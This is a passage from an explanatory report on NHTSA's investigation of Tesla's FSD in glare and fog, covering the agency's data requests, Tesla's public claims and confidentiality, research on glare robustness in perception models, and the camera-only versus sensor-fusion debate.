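In the letter, NHTSA also names two pieces of Tesla software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", without defining them. NHTSA asks about their failsafe triggers and thresholds and whether each crashed car had the Ranker, so they are probably an older and a newer version of the degradation detector, or parts of it.

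For each, NHTSA asked how many examples Tesla used to train, to adjust and to test the software, and how many of them contain fog, glare or airborne dust. The counts matter because a detector trained on a million images may still do badly when the sun is low over a highway if only a few hundred of those images show that. The agency also asked for ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe. Those would at least let investigators check whether "glare" in Tesla's data means a blinding sun straight ahead or a mild reflection off a wet road.

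Tesla also has to give the threshold and the counts of true and false positives and negatives, from which anyone could calculate the shares s and f in the formula above. But the counts could easily make the alerts look more reliable than they are on the road. If half of the images in a test set are degraded, about 99 per cent of the alerts from the detector in the first example will be correct, because the set has so few clear images that could trigger a false alarm. On the road, where 1 per cent of minutes are degraded, fewer than half of its alerts are correct. The agency therefore needs the mix of conditions in the test as well as the error counts, and it has asked for both.

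It is also unclear whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds when it introduced the direct photon counting that Musk had described. If the new input changes the detector's scores for the same scene, an old threshold may no longer catch the same share of degraded views. The agency asked which cars and software versions have direct photon counting and whether it would have helped in each crash.

Detection distance may be the most useful figure the letter requests. NHTSA asked Tesla for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect an object, and the greatest at which it can classify one, in clear conditions, in fog, in smoke, and in glare or direct sunlight. If Tesla has no such measurements, it must describe how it expects performance to fall.

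These distances would allow "degraded" visibility to be defined by whether the car can see far enough ahead to stop. If FSD can recognise a stopped car at 150 metres in clear weather but only at 50 metres in glare, then a car travelling at 65 mph in glare is going too fast to stop in time, regardless of how the image looks. A detector based on this definition would compare the current sight distance with the stopping distance, and it could slow the car instead of only warning the driver.

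NHTSA also wants to know the length of each step between fog or glare coming into view and the driver taking over: how long the system takes to recognise the condition, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches itself off. Tesla has to say whether the car brakes, slows or steers before or when the system switches off, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

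### The "Radar Saves Us" document

The request that drew the most attention concerns an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla gave NHTSA during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA wrote that the document "appears particularly relevant" to design changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The agency asked for all emails and meeting notes about the document, the technical reports and test records behind it, and an explanation of how it relates to any design changes affecting the alleged defect.

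Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA appears to know what the document contains. Electrek acknowledges this but thinks the document "almost certainly" includes an analysis showing that radar catches situations that cameras miss. If it does, Electrek argues, the document could show that Tesla sold camera-only cars despite knowing of a safety gap and a proven remedy.

That is possible, but a three-word title is weak evidence for it. The document could be a systematic comparison of thousands of drives, one engineer's case for keeping radar, or a collection of incidents in which radar helped. It might also concern fog and moving traffic, where radar works best, and have little to do with stopped cars, whose echoes are hard to tell from those of signs and barriers. Its date also matters, because an analysis from before mid-2021 would describe the cameras and software of that time, while one from after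 the Rimrock crash would be more relevant to what Tesla knew about the cars now on the road.

NHTSA has read the document, and the agency's description suggests that it discusses the limits of cameras. Whether it is evidence of a defect will depend on the tests behind it, which is presumably why the agency asked for them.

The agency also asked Tesla to define "regressions", a word the company often uses in its internal documents as a measure of performance. In software engineering, a regression is usually something that a new version does worse than the old one. The agency also requested any tests in poor visibility from before and after Tesla moved to cameras alone. Comparing those results could be more informative than the document with the memorable title.

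### Claims about driving in all conditions

A driver who believes FSD can handle glare has less reason to watch for it. NHTSA therefore selected 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk and asked whether each is accurate, whether it implies more capability or automation than the system has, and whether Tesla has taken or planned steps to revise or clarify it.

Several of the posts are about visibility. Tesla wrote on X that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", in reply to a video a driver had filmed from inside the car. In another post, it said that FSD is not limited to "select highways or specific conditions". Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a video post that said FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

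Other statements on the list are about driver attention. When a user asked about texting while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Musk also shared a video of a driver who made and drank espresso with legs crossed away from the pedals and said that a nap might be possible.

Tesla could answer that most of its own posts on the list use the name "FSD Supervised", and that a footnote on its website says the driver must supervise the car. Some of the claims may also be true in a narrow sense. A car that gets through one snowstorm can drive in a whiteout, but that doesn't show how often it fails in one or whether it will warn the driver when it does. A driver who has read that FSD works in all conditions may well assume that a silent yellow message about degraded cameras means a minor fault.

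NHTSA had raised the matter before. Tanya Topka, the director of its Office of Defects Investigation, wrote an email about a function that seemed to encourage drowsy drivers to switch FSD on (Topka, 2025). Topka asked whether Tesla still stood by its manuals, which tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times, and how those instructions fitted with the company's public statements. One of these statements, from August 2025, promised an update that would "reduce the need for driver attention".

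The July 2026 letter also requires Tesla to list the activities it considers acceptable while FSD is driving and assess how they affect a driver's ability to take over in poor visibility. Tesla must also assess how well customers' expectations match what the system can do in those conditions. These answers could matter as much as the error counts, because they bear on whether it is reasonable to expect a driver to make up for a late alert.

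### What Tesla has answered

Tesla has replied to the agency several times, but almost none of its answers are public. Its first reply was due on December 18, 2024, but NHTSA (2024) gave it until January 31, 2025, to answer the question about warnings and alerts. The public part of the December reply is a letter, *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), in which Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked material secret "in perpetuity". The company argued that competitors could use the material to improve their own vehicles, and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear Tesla's brand.

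Tesla again claimed confidentiality when it answered follow-up questions in the summer of 2025. The claim covered the entire response, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Nine days before the upgrade to an engineering analysis, Tesla requested confidentiality for marked material in its data on eight reported incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

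Tesla points out that NHTSA has long kept this kind of information confidential, and the company's training methods and alert code would probably be valuable to a rival. It is less clear what a rival would gain from knowing how many seconds before a crash a driver received an alert. Outsiders currently cannot check Tesla's estimate that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes, or find out which three.

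Tesla's answers to the July 2026 letter were due on August 12. A week earlier, Tesla asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, and the next day NHTSA extended the deadline for those eight to September 23, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include the requests on "Radar Saves Us", the data on individual crashes, photon counting and false braking. The answers on training data, error counts, detection distances, the change of the alert to yellow and the 15 public statements were still due in August.

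No substantive answer to the letter appears to have become public by December 2026, though Tesla may have answered in full confidentially. There was also no sign by then that NHTSA had closed EA26002 or that Tesla had recalled any cars over the alleged defect. In its letters of November 2024 and July 2026, the agency asked Tesla whether it intended to file a recall for each relevant software change and, if not, to give its technical or legal grounds.

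Tesla has meanwhile continued to change the software. The release notes for FSD v14.3.9, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6*, mention an upgrade to the part of the network that interprets camera images, "improving understanding in rare and low-visibility scenarios", but give no figures for the improvement. With better recognition in glare, FSD would miss fewer stopped cars, but drivers would still need a timely alert for those it missed.

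## Experiments on glare, training data and unfamiliar inputs

Tesla gave no figures for the improvement in low-visibility scenes that it announced with FSD v14.3.9, but academic researchers have measured similar changes in other software. Their experiments also bear on whether cars miss things in low sun because glare destroys the image or because the software fails to use an image that is good enough. The crash investigations mostly left that question open.

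Any of three problems can cause a driving system to miss a stopped vehicle. The vehicle may be an ordinary car in light that was rare in the network's training data. It may be something that is hard for the network to recognise in any light, such as a lorry lying on its side. Or the pixels that should show the vehicle may be saturated, so the image contains no trace of it. More training data can help with unusual light and unusual objects. It cannot recover a vehicle lost to saturation, but it could train the system to slow down when part of the road is no longer visible.

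### Real, painted and simulated sun

The ideal experiment would photograph the same car in the same place with and without the sun in the frame. This is almost impossible on a public road because the traffic moves on before the sun leaves the frame.

Real recordings of glare accurately capture the scattered light, the noise and the camera's exposure changes. But they come without a matching picture without glare, so if a detector does badly on them, the cause could be the glare, the road, the camera or the objects in the scene. They are also scarce. Researchers often test software in real bad conditions using a dataset called ACDC. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) lists its conditions as fog, night, rain and snow, which leaves out sun glare.

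Digitally adding glare to ordinary pictures produces matched pairs that differ only in the glare, but the results depend on how realistic the added glare is. The original picture was taken without the sun in view, so its exposure was longer than it would have been with the camera facing the sun. Brightening the finished picture also leaves out the photon noise that real stray light adds.

Simulators give researchers the most control, because they can set the sun's position, repeat a drive exactly and see whether the car would have stopped. The results depend on the settings and on how well the simulator reproduces the effect of glare on a camera image. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a run in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, in which the software did not reliably recognise a stop sign as the car approached it in "severe sun glare".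 The sun's altitude in that run was −10 degrees, which would normally put it below the horizon, so the run may have tested twilight as much as glare. The researchers had also altered the sign to confuse the software, so the failure can't be attributed to light alone.

### Traffic signs in the Florida sun

The most direct evidence on training data comes from research on traffic signs. Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022) recorded 40 hours and 25 minutes of dashcam video around Orlando for *GLARE* and kept the parts that showed both sun glare and a traffic sign, which came to 18 minutes and 11 seconds, or 0.75 per cent of the video. From these parts they took 2,157 images showing 41 kinds of sign.

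They then trained seven detectors in three ways: on LISA, an established collection of US traffic signs without strong sun glare; on their own glare images; and on both. They tested every version on glare images held back from training. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more signs and reports fewer that aren't there. A detection counted if the area shared by its box and the true one was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

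| Training images | Average score in glare | Lowest of the seven | Highest of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (no strong glare) | 34.7 | 17.0 | 57.4 |
| GLARE | 59.2 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| Both | 67.9 | 60.7 | 73.9 |

Retraining a detector does not change the test images, so if it then finds a sign that it missed before, the sign must have been visible in the pixels. Saturation had therefore not erased many of the signs that the LISA-trained detectors missed. The detectors knew these kinds of signs but had not learned to recognize them in that light.

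The 24.5-point gain probably overstates how much the glare in the training images helped. The GLARE-trained detectors also had the advantage of training on images from the same Orlando dashcams and streets as the test images, and Gray and colleagues had no glare-free training images from those cameras and streets to separate the two effects. About half of the sign types appear in only one video, so some test images came from the same drive as the training images. The test for the LISA-trained detectors was also slightly different, because it included only the sign types in their training data.

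The choice of network mattered too. One detector, TOOD, scored 57.4 without training on any GLARE images, close to the average for detectors trained on them. A traffic sign is also an easier target than a stopped car, because it has a standard shape and colours chosen to stand out.

### A painted sun that changed almost nothing

A much larger benchmark seems at first to contradict the GLARE results. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) corrupted standard driving datasets in 27 ways, each at five strengths. The resulting test sets include KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. The detectors had to place each object in three dimensions, which is harder than drawing a box around it in an image. One corruption, "strong sunlight", added a sun to the camera images and noise to some of the lidar measurements.

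The table gives the nuScenes-C scores of the four camera-only detectors. The noise in the last column imitates the noise a camera produces in low light or when it is faulty.

| Detector | Undamaged | Strong sunlight | Fog | Camera noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 23.9 | 17.2 | 13.5 | 4.0 |
| PGD | 23.2 | 22.8 | 12.8 | 4.3 |
| DETR3D | 34.7 | 34.7 | 27.9 | 14.9 |
| BEVFormer | 41.7 | 41.7 | 32.8 | 15.0 |

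The sun hardly changed the results for three of the four, but this does not show that they would work when driving into a sunset. The painted sun is 30 to 70 pixels in size, so even the largest covers only about 1 per cent of the picture and will seldom overlap an object. The score is also an average over every object in view. At Rimrock, by contrast, the sun was just above the spot where the 4Runner stood.

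The noise column looks more alarming for driving at dusk, but its five strengths don't correspond to measured light levels, so nobody can say how dark an evening it represents. Real night recordings from nuScenes give a better idea, but something besides darkness must also have made them harder, perhaps too few examples of some kinds of object. The camera-based detector BEVFormer scored 41.9 by day and 21.2 by night, but CenterPoint, which uses lidar and so doesn't depend on daylight, fell by almost the same proportion, from 56.7 to 31.0.

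Researchers still use these test sets. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses real recordings for fog but KITTI-C for strong sunlight. A good score on the KITTI-C sunlight test is weak evidence of how well a system detects objects when the sun is low and directly ahead.

### Glare in front of the hazard

If the position of the glare matters more than its presence, an experiment should control the position. Guo and Song (2026) did this in *Hidden Hazards* with three current driving models. These vision-language-action models take camera images and a short instruction, such as "turn left", and produce a path for the next few seconds.

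Guo and Song chose 691 moments from nuScenes in which a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian was in the car's way. They added synthetic glare either over that road user or at the same height on the opposite side of the image. The glare has a bright core, a wide bloom and a veil over the whole frame, and it clips values beyond the sensor's range, so it produces saturation as well as low contrast. They counted a plan as a collision if it would have taken the car into the road user's actual position at that moment.

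The first model, AutoVLA, planned a collision in 16.1 per cent of scenes with clear pictures. Moderate glare on the far side of the frame made no real difference (15.7 per cent). The same glare over the road user raised the rate to 19.9 per cent, and stronger glare raised it to 20.9 per cent. With the stronger glare, the model started planning a collision in 44 scenes and stopped planning one in 11.

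In 86 per cent of the scenes with a collision only under strong glare, AutoVLA's plan took the car farther than its plan from the clear picture. In other words, AutoVLA tended to plan as if the road were empty when glare hid a road user. Another model, Impromptu-VLA, also planned to travel slightly farther in glare that hid the road user.

Qwen-Drive planned more cautiously. When strong glare hid the road user, it planned to travel about 0.6 metres less over five seconds, and its collision rate hardly changed. This suggests that a model can learn to slow down when glare hides part of the scene. The caution was not very dependable, though. Moderate glare on the far side of the frame slightly increased the planned distance and raised the collision rate by 2.8 points. On a second set of 599 scenes, drawn from night, rain and daytime recordings, strong glare over the road user raised the rate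 from 5.2 to 11.5 per cent.

AutoVLA uses four frames from each camera, taken over the last second and a half. When Guo and Song added glare to only the newest frame, AutoVLA's collision rate was 16.6 per cent, almost the same as with clear images, apparently because the earlier frames still showed the road user. For a model that uses earlier frames in this way, a flash of sun between two trees should do much less harm than a steady drive into the sunset.

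The scenes were all at city speeds. In half of them, the car was moving at 1.9 metres per second (about 4 mph) or less, and the typical road user was 19 metres away. The models also never drove the car, so they had no chance to correct a bad plan half a second later. The experiment is good evidence that hiding an object can make a driving model carry on as if the object were not there, but it doesn't give a crash rate for highways.

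### Cleaning the picture

Another approach leaves the detector unchanged and removes the glare before the image reaches it. Alam and colleagues compared nine methods, some designed for glare and others for related problems, such as removing haze, blur or reflections.

Alam and colleagues' own method uses a process called deconvolution. If the way a lens spreads light is known, software can calculate how much stray light each bright point has added to the rest of the picture and subtract it. The calculation goes wrong when the light source has saturated its pixels, because a pixel at its maximum might represent a lamp just over the sensor's limit or one a thousand times brighter. If the software treats a much brighter lamp as one just over the limit, it subtracts far too little. The method therefore estimates the lamp's true brightness from the darkest parts of the picture, where a patch that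 should be almost black but looks grey shows how much stray light is reaching it.

This can restore a pale, washed-out car next to the sun but not one inside the saturated patch, because the method replaces that patch with an estimate of the light source. It also needs enough dark areas to work from, and a bright, empty highway may have few.

For most of their tests, Alam and colleagues photographed a laboratory scene of a tunnel once with strong light sources and once in even light. They ran the same software on both versions and measured how far the results differed. No method was best at every task. Removing haze helped the software follow objects from frame to frame in moderate glare, but it left dark spots that interfered with finding objects and judging distance. Methods that sharpen local contrast helped the software identify objects at high exposures but often made them harder to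 find. The deconvolution method did best overall, but its results worsened at the highest exposures, as expected when more of the picture is saturated.

They also tried eight of the methods on a few night images from a real car. Some of the results are in this table.

| Treatment | People found | All objects found | Points found on lane lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 15 | 316 |
| Alam and colleagues' deconvolution | 3 | 17 | 388 |
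| Haze removal (PFFNet) | 2 | 14 | 193 |
| Reflection removal | 1 | 13 | 313 |
| Local contrast enhancement | 1 | 13 | 12 |

The detector found fewer people after five of the eight treatments than it did in the untreated pictures. The sample is tiny, and the glare came from headlights at night rather than the sun, but the result suggests that making a picture look better to a person can make it worse for a detector.

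Detectors do best on the kind of picture they trained on. Alam and colleagues compared ways of encoding brightness and got the best results from ordinary gamma-encoded pictures, in which the camera has compressed the bright end of the range. They attribute this to the training data, which used the same encoding. By the same logic, the direct photon counts that Elon Musk described would help only a network trained on them.

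More recent studies also found little benefit from existing glare-removal methods. Guo and Song tested Flare7K++, a network built to remove lens flare, with two models, and it did not lower the collision rate of either. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested flare-removal methods on the flashing lights of emergency vehicles. The methods made the pictures cleaner but did not improve detection much, and they ran too slowly for driving. The team got better results by removing the flare with their own network, running a second copy of the detector trained on pictures of emergency lights, and combining its detections with those of the original. This raised the average confidence score for cars by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

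Guo and Song got their best results with software that keeps the last clear frame and uses it to fill in the part of the new frame lost to glare. If more than a quarter of the new frame is lost, the software replaces it entirely with the last clear one. On the 599 scenes, this cut Qwen-Drive's collision rate in strong glare from 11.5 to 7.7 per cent. AutoVLA's rate fell from 25.3 to 23.4 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

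The idea suits slow traffic better than a highway. The borrowed frame was at least two seconds old. At 65 mph a car covers 58 metres in that time, so a stopped vehicle 75 metres ahead would appear 133 metres away in the old frame. And if the car rounds a bend straight into the sun, as at Rimrock, the obstacle may not be visible in any earlier frame.

### Which extra training data helps

Simply adding more training pictures doesn't seem to be enough. Gray and colleagues tested a version of the YOLOv8 detector already trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The COCO training raised the detector's score in glare from 58.7 to 61.7 when they then trained it with glare images, but lowered the score slightly, from 24.7 to 22.3, when they then trained it with LISA alone. Dong and colleagues tried several standard ways of adding variety, such as blending training pictures or pasting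 parts of one into another, and found that they hardly improved resistance to damage.

Training on the specific condition works much better, at least on the same test. In *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a general-purpose image network called the Segment Anything Model as part of a detector with cameras and lidar. With the standard version of the network, the detector scored 57.9 in the "strong sunlight" condition of nuScenes-C. After they trained the network on driving images, including some with the same kinds of corruption as the benchmark, the detector scored 68.6. This is evidence that it helps to cover a condition in training, but because both the training and the test used the same kind of simulated sunlight, it doesn't show how the detector would cope with a real sunset.

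The evidence on unfamiliar objects is thinner. Dong and colleagues stretched, skewed and turned the objects in their test pictures, which roughly imitates unusual shapes and poses. BEVFormer's score fell from 41.7 to 17.6 when they changed the size of objects by 4 to 20 per cent, and to 34.0 when they turned them by up to 10 degrees. Part of the first drop probably reflects errors in distance rather than recognition. A camera-only system estimates distance partly from size, so an enlarged car appears closer than it is, and the detector loses points for putting it in the wrong place.

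An overturned lorry is a much bigger change than a turn of 10 degrees. The image would show the roof or underside instead of the doors and lights the detector was trained to recognise. Training on pictures of lorries on their sides should help, as the glare images helped with signs, but more pictures of upright lorries would add little. Developers cannot collect examples of every unusual object that might lie on a road, so a training set that includes overturned lorries may still have no example of a boat that has come off its trailer.

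### How rare is low sun with a stopped vehicle?

Low sun is fairly common, and so are breakdowns. Together they are rare, because the two probabilities multiply.

The following calculation is an illustration with assumed numbers. Suppose that a car spends 1 per cent of its highway time heading into blinding low sun. Gray and colleagues' 0.75 per cent of usable footage is a very rough guide here, since they also threw away glare that had no traffic sign in it. Suppose too that the car meets a stopped vehicle in its own lane once in 1,000 hours, the rate assumed earlier for false braking. If the two are independent, the rate of both together is

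0.01 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

or once in 100,000 hours, which is 6.5 million miles at 65 mph.

| Source of driving data | Highway hours | Expected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | 1,100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 test cars, 2,000 hours each | 2 million | 20 |
| 3 million customers' cars, 100 hours each | 300 million | 3,000 |

The first row is about the size of BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving clips, each 40 seconds long. About 7 per cent of its training images are labelled as dawn or dusk, which amounts to fewer than 80 hours of driving. In many of those images the sun will be behind the car, behind a cloud or already below the horizon. Even if all the driving were on highways, one would expect the dawn and dusk footage to contain no stopped vehicle in the lane.

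The last row shows why companies with millions of cars on the road have an advantage. The developer still has to find the 3,000 examples among 300 million hours. A car that failed to detect a stopped vehicle will not flag the moment, so the developer has to rely on other clues, such as the driver suddenly braking.

Glare and stopped vehicles are also not independent, because glare causes crashes and crashes leave stopped vehicles in the road, as the first collision at Rimrock did. If stopped vehicles are three times as common in glare, the two occur together once in about 33,000 hours. Each further detail makes the combination rarer. If one in ten of those vehicles has a person standing next to it, glare, a stopped vehicle and a person occur together once in more than 300,000 hours.

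A good objection to this argument is that a detector may not need training images of stopped cars in glare if it has trained on plenty of moving cars in glare and plenty of stopped cars in ordinary light. In a single picture, a stopped car looks much like a moving one from behind. The GLARE results give this objection some support. Adding LISA's glare-free pictures to the glare images raised the average score in glare from 59.2 to 67.9, so what the detectors learned about signs in good light evidently helped them in glare.

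The objection is weaker for models that learn to drive directly from video, such as the three that Guo and Song tested. In nearly every example of highway glare, the traffic ahead keeps moving and the human driver keeps going. A model that copies human driving could therefore learn that a white patch over the lane is usually safe to drive into.

A developer who wants 95 per cent confidence that the system misses fewer than 1 in 100 stopped vehicles in low sun needs to test it on about 300 examples without a miss, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If one such example occurs per 100,000 hours of driving, collecting 300 takes 30 million hours.

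### Recognising an unfamiliar input

Since no dataset will cover everything, developers also try to make the software detect inputs unlike its training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Like the degraded-view detector that NHTSA asked Tesla about, it compares a score with a threshold.

The simplest score is the network's own confidence. A network that sorts objects into classes first gives each class a number, z, and then turns the numbers into probabilities:

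p(class) = exp(z of that class) / sum of exp(z) over all classes

If the highest probability is low, the software treats the object as unfamiliar. The weakness of this test is that the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the network gives a strange object raw scores of 4 for "lorry", 1 for "car" and 0 for "pedestrian". It reports a lorry with 94 per cent confidence. Scores of 14, 11 and 10 would give the same result, because only the differences between them count. The network can therefore report high confidence in "lorry" for an object that looks very little like one, provided it looks even less like anything else on the list.

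Other scores are meant to measure unfamiliarity more directly. One is high when the network's internal representation of an input is far from those of all its training examples. Another measures how much the outputs of several separately trained networks differ, on the theory that they will differ more on unfamiliar inputs. A third uses a network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary road images, and a badly rebuilt image is treated as unfamiliar.

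Whichever score they choose, developers often set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass, then report the percentage of unfamiliar inputs that also pass as the error rate. For a car, the 5 per cent of familiar inputs that fail may be the bigger nuisance. At 30 frames a second, flagging 5 per cent of ordinary frames produces 5,400 false flags an hour. Requiring ten flagged frames in a row would remove most of them, although false flags tend to come in runs because neighbouring frames look so alike. It would also take a third of a second, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 10 metres.

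### When the detector reports nothing

Many of these checks score an object only after the detector has put a box around it, so they cannot score a stopped vehicle that the detector misses.

Feldman and colleagues used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic fitted with emergency lights, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them flashing. They then ran four freely available detectors on the video. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that the Honda was a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights flashing, it fluctuated, and in three of the detectors it sometimes dropped below 0.4. In one pair of frames, the confidence of a detector called SSD fell from 0.98 to 0.03.

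A detector normally discards anything below a set confidence, often between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.03, the Honda is left out of the output, with no indication that the detector was unsure. Adding software to track objects between frames didn't solve the problem. The effect was strongest in the dark, which fits the emergency scenes that some Teslas drove into, but Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector and can't say how it would have behaved.

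A detection network can miss an overturned lorry in the same way, even in broad daylight. During training, everything without a label counts as background. A network that has learned to classify walls, bridges and road surfaces as background may also classify the lorry's underside that way, with high confidence.

Scoring the whole picture avoids the need for a box. It should work fairly well for glare, which changes much of the image at once, but it is less promising for an unfamiliar object far away. In the dashcam-like camera that Alam and colleagues used, a trailer 13 metres long and 2.6 metres high, lying across the road 75 metres ahead, would fill about 0.4 per cent of the picture, and the rest would look like an ordinary highway.

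A more targeted method is to map the glare itself. Esfahani and Wang (2021), in *Robust Glare Detection*, collected 200 pictures from the web, marked the areas of glare by hand and trained a network to find them. It gives every pixel a score, and a standard procedure then picks the threshold that best splits the scores into two groups. The best version found 76 per cent of the glare pixels on average, but only 45 per cent of the pixels it marked were really glare. Its F1 score, which combines those two measures on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49. (It classified 87 per cent of all pixels correctly, which sounds better than it is, because most pixels in most pictures contain no glare.)

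A modest result is unsurprising with 200 training pictures, and a carmaker with far more data could presumably do better. But part of the difficulty will remain, because Esfahani and Wang's network looks for bright, pale, low-contrast areas, and clouds, snow and the side of a white trailer also fit that description.

The software could also slow the car unless it recognises clear road for at least the car's stopping distance, rather than driving on unless it recognises an obstacle. A white patch of glare would fail that test, and so would a lorry's underside, whether or not the network had a class for either. Some puddles, shadows and fresh patches of tarmac would fail too, so the car would also brake for those.

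## Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

A car that uses only cameras and slows down unless it recognises clear road will also slow down for shadows and fresh tarmac. Lidar could prevent many of these unnecessary slowdowns by measuring that the surface is flat. Developers disagree about whether the extra sensor is worth having. Tesla (2025) describes its approach as "a camera-only architecture with neural networks", while Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, combines cameras with lidar and radar.

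### Why Tesla removed radar

In May 2021 Tesla announced that new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would no longer have radar, as Claims Journal (2021) reported. Elon Musk had called radar one of the last "crutches" the company wanted to do without.

Musk argues that people built roads for drivers who use their eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. He also argued that radar made the combined system worse. In private messages from May 2021, published in Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025), he wrote that Tesla's vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise".

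A radar that measures height poorly can't reliably tell a stopped car from a bridge. If the camera shows a clear road and the radar detects something solid, the car must either brake for some bridges or disregard the radar, in which case the radar adds little protection against stopped vehicles. The Teslas that crashed at Williston, Delray Beach and Culver City all had radar.

But Musk also told Electrek in 2021 that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", though he said no such radar existed. He was objecting to the radar available to Tesla at the time, not to a second sensor in principle.

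CarAdvice's *Elon Musk overruled Tesla engineers on removing high-tech radars* summarises a Washington Post investigation which found that some of Tesla's engineers disagreed with the decision to remove radar. They warned that raindrops or bright sunlight on the cameras could cause basic perception errors and crashes. Musk overruled them, and Tesla also switched off the radars in cars it had already sold. Autoblog (2023) adds, from the same investigation, that Musk wanted to cut costs and that crashes increased after the change. The increase is weak evidence against relying on cameras alone, because Tesla was also giving its driving software to many more people at the same time. Arizona police later named sun glare as a factor in the Rimrock crash, which gives some support to the engineers' warning about sunlight.

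Fortune (2021) reported that NHTSA stopped listing the affected cars as having automatic emergency braking and three other safety features. Consumer Reports withdrew its "Top Pick" rating, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety planned to withdraw its top award. All three acted because the equipment had changed, not because the cars had failed tests.

Removing radar did not end false braking. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, many of which had no radar.

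### What "direct photon counting" can improve

By 2025 Musk was saying that Tesla had solved glare by using the camera's photon counts directly. NHTSA summarises this as a claimed breakthrough that "eliminates the degradation" glare causes in the camera system.

An ordinary camera pixel collects electric charge during the exposure rather than registering photons one by one. A converter turns the total charge into a number, for example from 0 to 4,095. An image processor then compresses these numbers into a viewable picture, often with only 256 levels of brightness.

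That compression can hide a car. In the earlier example, with the sun five degrees from the line of sight, the road had a luminance of 1,000 cd/m² and the stopped car 500. Stray light added 16,000 to each, so the camera received 17,000 for the road and 16,500 for the car. The table shows what the camera would record at two exposures, assuming a typical brightness curve for the processed picture.

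| Reading | Road | Stopped car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, exposure set for up to 20,000 cd/m² | 3,481 | 3,378 | 103 |
| Processed picture, same exposure | 237 | 234 | 3 |
| Raw, exposure set for up to 15,000 cd/m² | 4,095 | 4,095 | 0 |

Video compression can easily erase a difference of 3 levels, and a viewer would see a blank white road. The raw difference of 103 is much easier to use. Random noise would blur it in any single pixel, but a car 75 metres away covers several hundred pixels on the dashcam-like camera described earlier, and averaging them removes most of the noise. Musk is therefore right that a car can sometimes detect an obstacle that is invisible in the published footage.

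In the last row of the table, a slightly longer exposure brings both pixels to their maximum, so the raw data contain no trace of the car. A shorter exposure can keep those pixels below their maximum, but the pixels around the sun will almost always saturate.

Raw data also does not remove stray light. A pixel adds up all the light that reaches it, so its reading does not show which light came from the car and which was scattered by the windscreen. Software can subtract an even haze but not the noise it adds, and streaks on dirty glass are harder to estimate. Reading the raw data lets a camera work in stronger glare than before, but it does not eliminate the problem.

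Tesla gave NHTSA a presentation on direct photon counting on July 22, 2025, and asked the agency to keep it confidential. Tesla's letter mentions data from low-visibility situations, so NHTSA has some evidence that outsiders can't check. In March 2026 the agency wrote that it did not know when Tesla had deployed "the update", which could mean photon counting or the new degradation detection software. In July 2026 it asked which cars use photon counting, which suggests that it still had no complete answer.

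### When the sensors disagree

Musk restated his objection to mixed sensors in August 2025. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he wrote, arguing that this "sensor contention" makes driving less safe. Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, replied that sensor fusion can combine the readings instead of choosing between them. It weights each reading by how reliable that sensor is, so the combined estimate is better than any single one.

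A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the odds that a stopped car is in the lane at a given moment are 1 to 10,000. Lidar reports a car-sized object, which it does for 95 per cent of stopped cars and 0.1 per cent of empty lanes, so the report multiplies the odds by 950. The camera reports nothing. If it misses only 1 stopped car in 100, its silence multiplies the odds by about 0.01:

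1/10,000 × 950 × 0.01 ≈ 1/1,050

The lidar reading is almost certainly a mistake, and the car should drive on. In glare, however, the camera might miss half of all stopped cars, so its silence multiplies the odds by only 0.5:

1/10,000 × 950 × 0.5 ≈ 1/21

A nearly 5 per cent chance of hitting a stopped car is plenty of reason to slow down. The two sensors' readings conflict in the same way in both cases, but the right response depends on the light.

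Musk's question therefore has an answer, but it works only if the software can detect when glare has impaired the camera. Otherwise, the camera's faulty output will override a correct lidar or radar detection. Ford's Mach-E, which had both a camera and radar, may have failed in a similar way in the dark in Philadelphia. A late detection, probably by radar, wasn't enough to trigger the brakes.

### Lidar in sunlight

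Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in complete darkness. It also measures the distance to an object whether or not the software can identify it. For example, a lorry on its side reflects laser pulses just as an upright one does.

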